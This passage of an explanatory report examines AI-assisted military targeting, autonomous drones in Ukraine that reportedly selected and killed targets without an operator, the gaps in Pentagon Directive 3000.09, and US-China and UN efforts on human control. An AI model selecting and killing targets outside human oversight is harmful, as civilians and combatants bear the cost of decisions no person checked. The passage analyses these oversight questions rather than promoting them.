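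Better results would not settle the ICRC's ethical objection, however. Someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill another person will object to an algorithm even if it decides more accurately, while someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths will want the more accurate arrangement.

### Recent uses of AI in target selection

Several armed forces use AI to help find or choose targets, but public accounts rarely show how much operators relied on it. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026, and that automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine.

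US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in early 2026, and Homeland Security Newswire credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve that pace. The claimed rate is about one target every 86 seconds across the whole force. Many teams worked at once and may have chosen some of the targets long before the war, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent checking each one.

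During the same war, a strike hit an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV mentions the strike in its report on AI targeting but does not link it to AI, so there is no basis for treating it as a case of automation bias.

Two other reports concern drones that may have chosen their own targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that autonomous drones first killed soldiers in 2024 near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, when a group of ten drones killed at least two people. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who has described the operation in interviews. Homeland Security Newswire is more cautious, saying that the deaths reportedly happened after the drones lost their communications link.

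A Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, left more physical evidence. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and visual recognition software in the wreckage, and apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself completely. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, people had directed the drone towards the petrol station, and the software then picked a specific target there, probably the propane tanks. The deaths and the hardware are well established, but how the operators and the software divided the work is inferred from the wreckage.

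If these accounts are right, no operator saw a recommendation before the attack, so nobody could have deferred to one. The relevant human judgement came earlier, when somebody decided that the software was good enough to use there. A person can rely too much on a machine at that stage too, but the experiments with case-by-case advice provide little evidence about it.

### What the rules require

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists January 2023 as the latest update. In June 2026, the White House ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Within a week of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to object to a rapid revision. Gallego (2026)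 was concerned about the risks to American and allied forces if a new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Supervised systems are exempt from this approval if they strike equipment, such as missiles, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot and Aegis do.

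Several of the directive's requirements bear on overreliance:

- Operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Clearer information of this kind might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.
- Training must cover the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.
- Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must confirm that its design and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement, and that someone will monitor changes that could cause failures.
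- Testers must assess such a weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes decoys, jamming and faulty interaction between people and machines.

The Pentagon's directive is stricter than the FDA's approach to clinical software in one respect, because the Pentagon has to show that the arrangement permits human judgement rather than assume it. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of errors that operators must catch, so a design could meet the requirement even if hurried operators never use their judgement.

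The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that ranks targets for a commander may therefore fall outside its requirements, even though the commander's reliance on it could decide who dies. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs force should count as a weapon system. CSIS also wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so this demand does not come only from opponents of the technology. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

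Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A defense official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator in the loop. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office and co-authored the aircraft experiments, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

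The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. It also tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same story. A person who monitors has to notice an error in time to stop it, and complacency does most harm in that role. By contrast, a US Senate committee has endorsed a 2026 draft defence bill that would turn the directive's duty of appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

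#### The understanding between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

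The reported wording leaves most practical questions open. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets is involved in the decision, even after looking closely at only ten of them. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put the earlier commitment in a written statement, and a Chinese government summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

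#### International talks

Other governments use different standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how much checking a person must do.

A draft in the UN talks on autonomous weapons would have required a person to verify any AI-selected target before a strike. American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed in September 2026, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. In November, the countries in the talks agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Banner and Backbone reports that some of them had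 rejected the word "negotiate", and that the instrument may not be legally binding.
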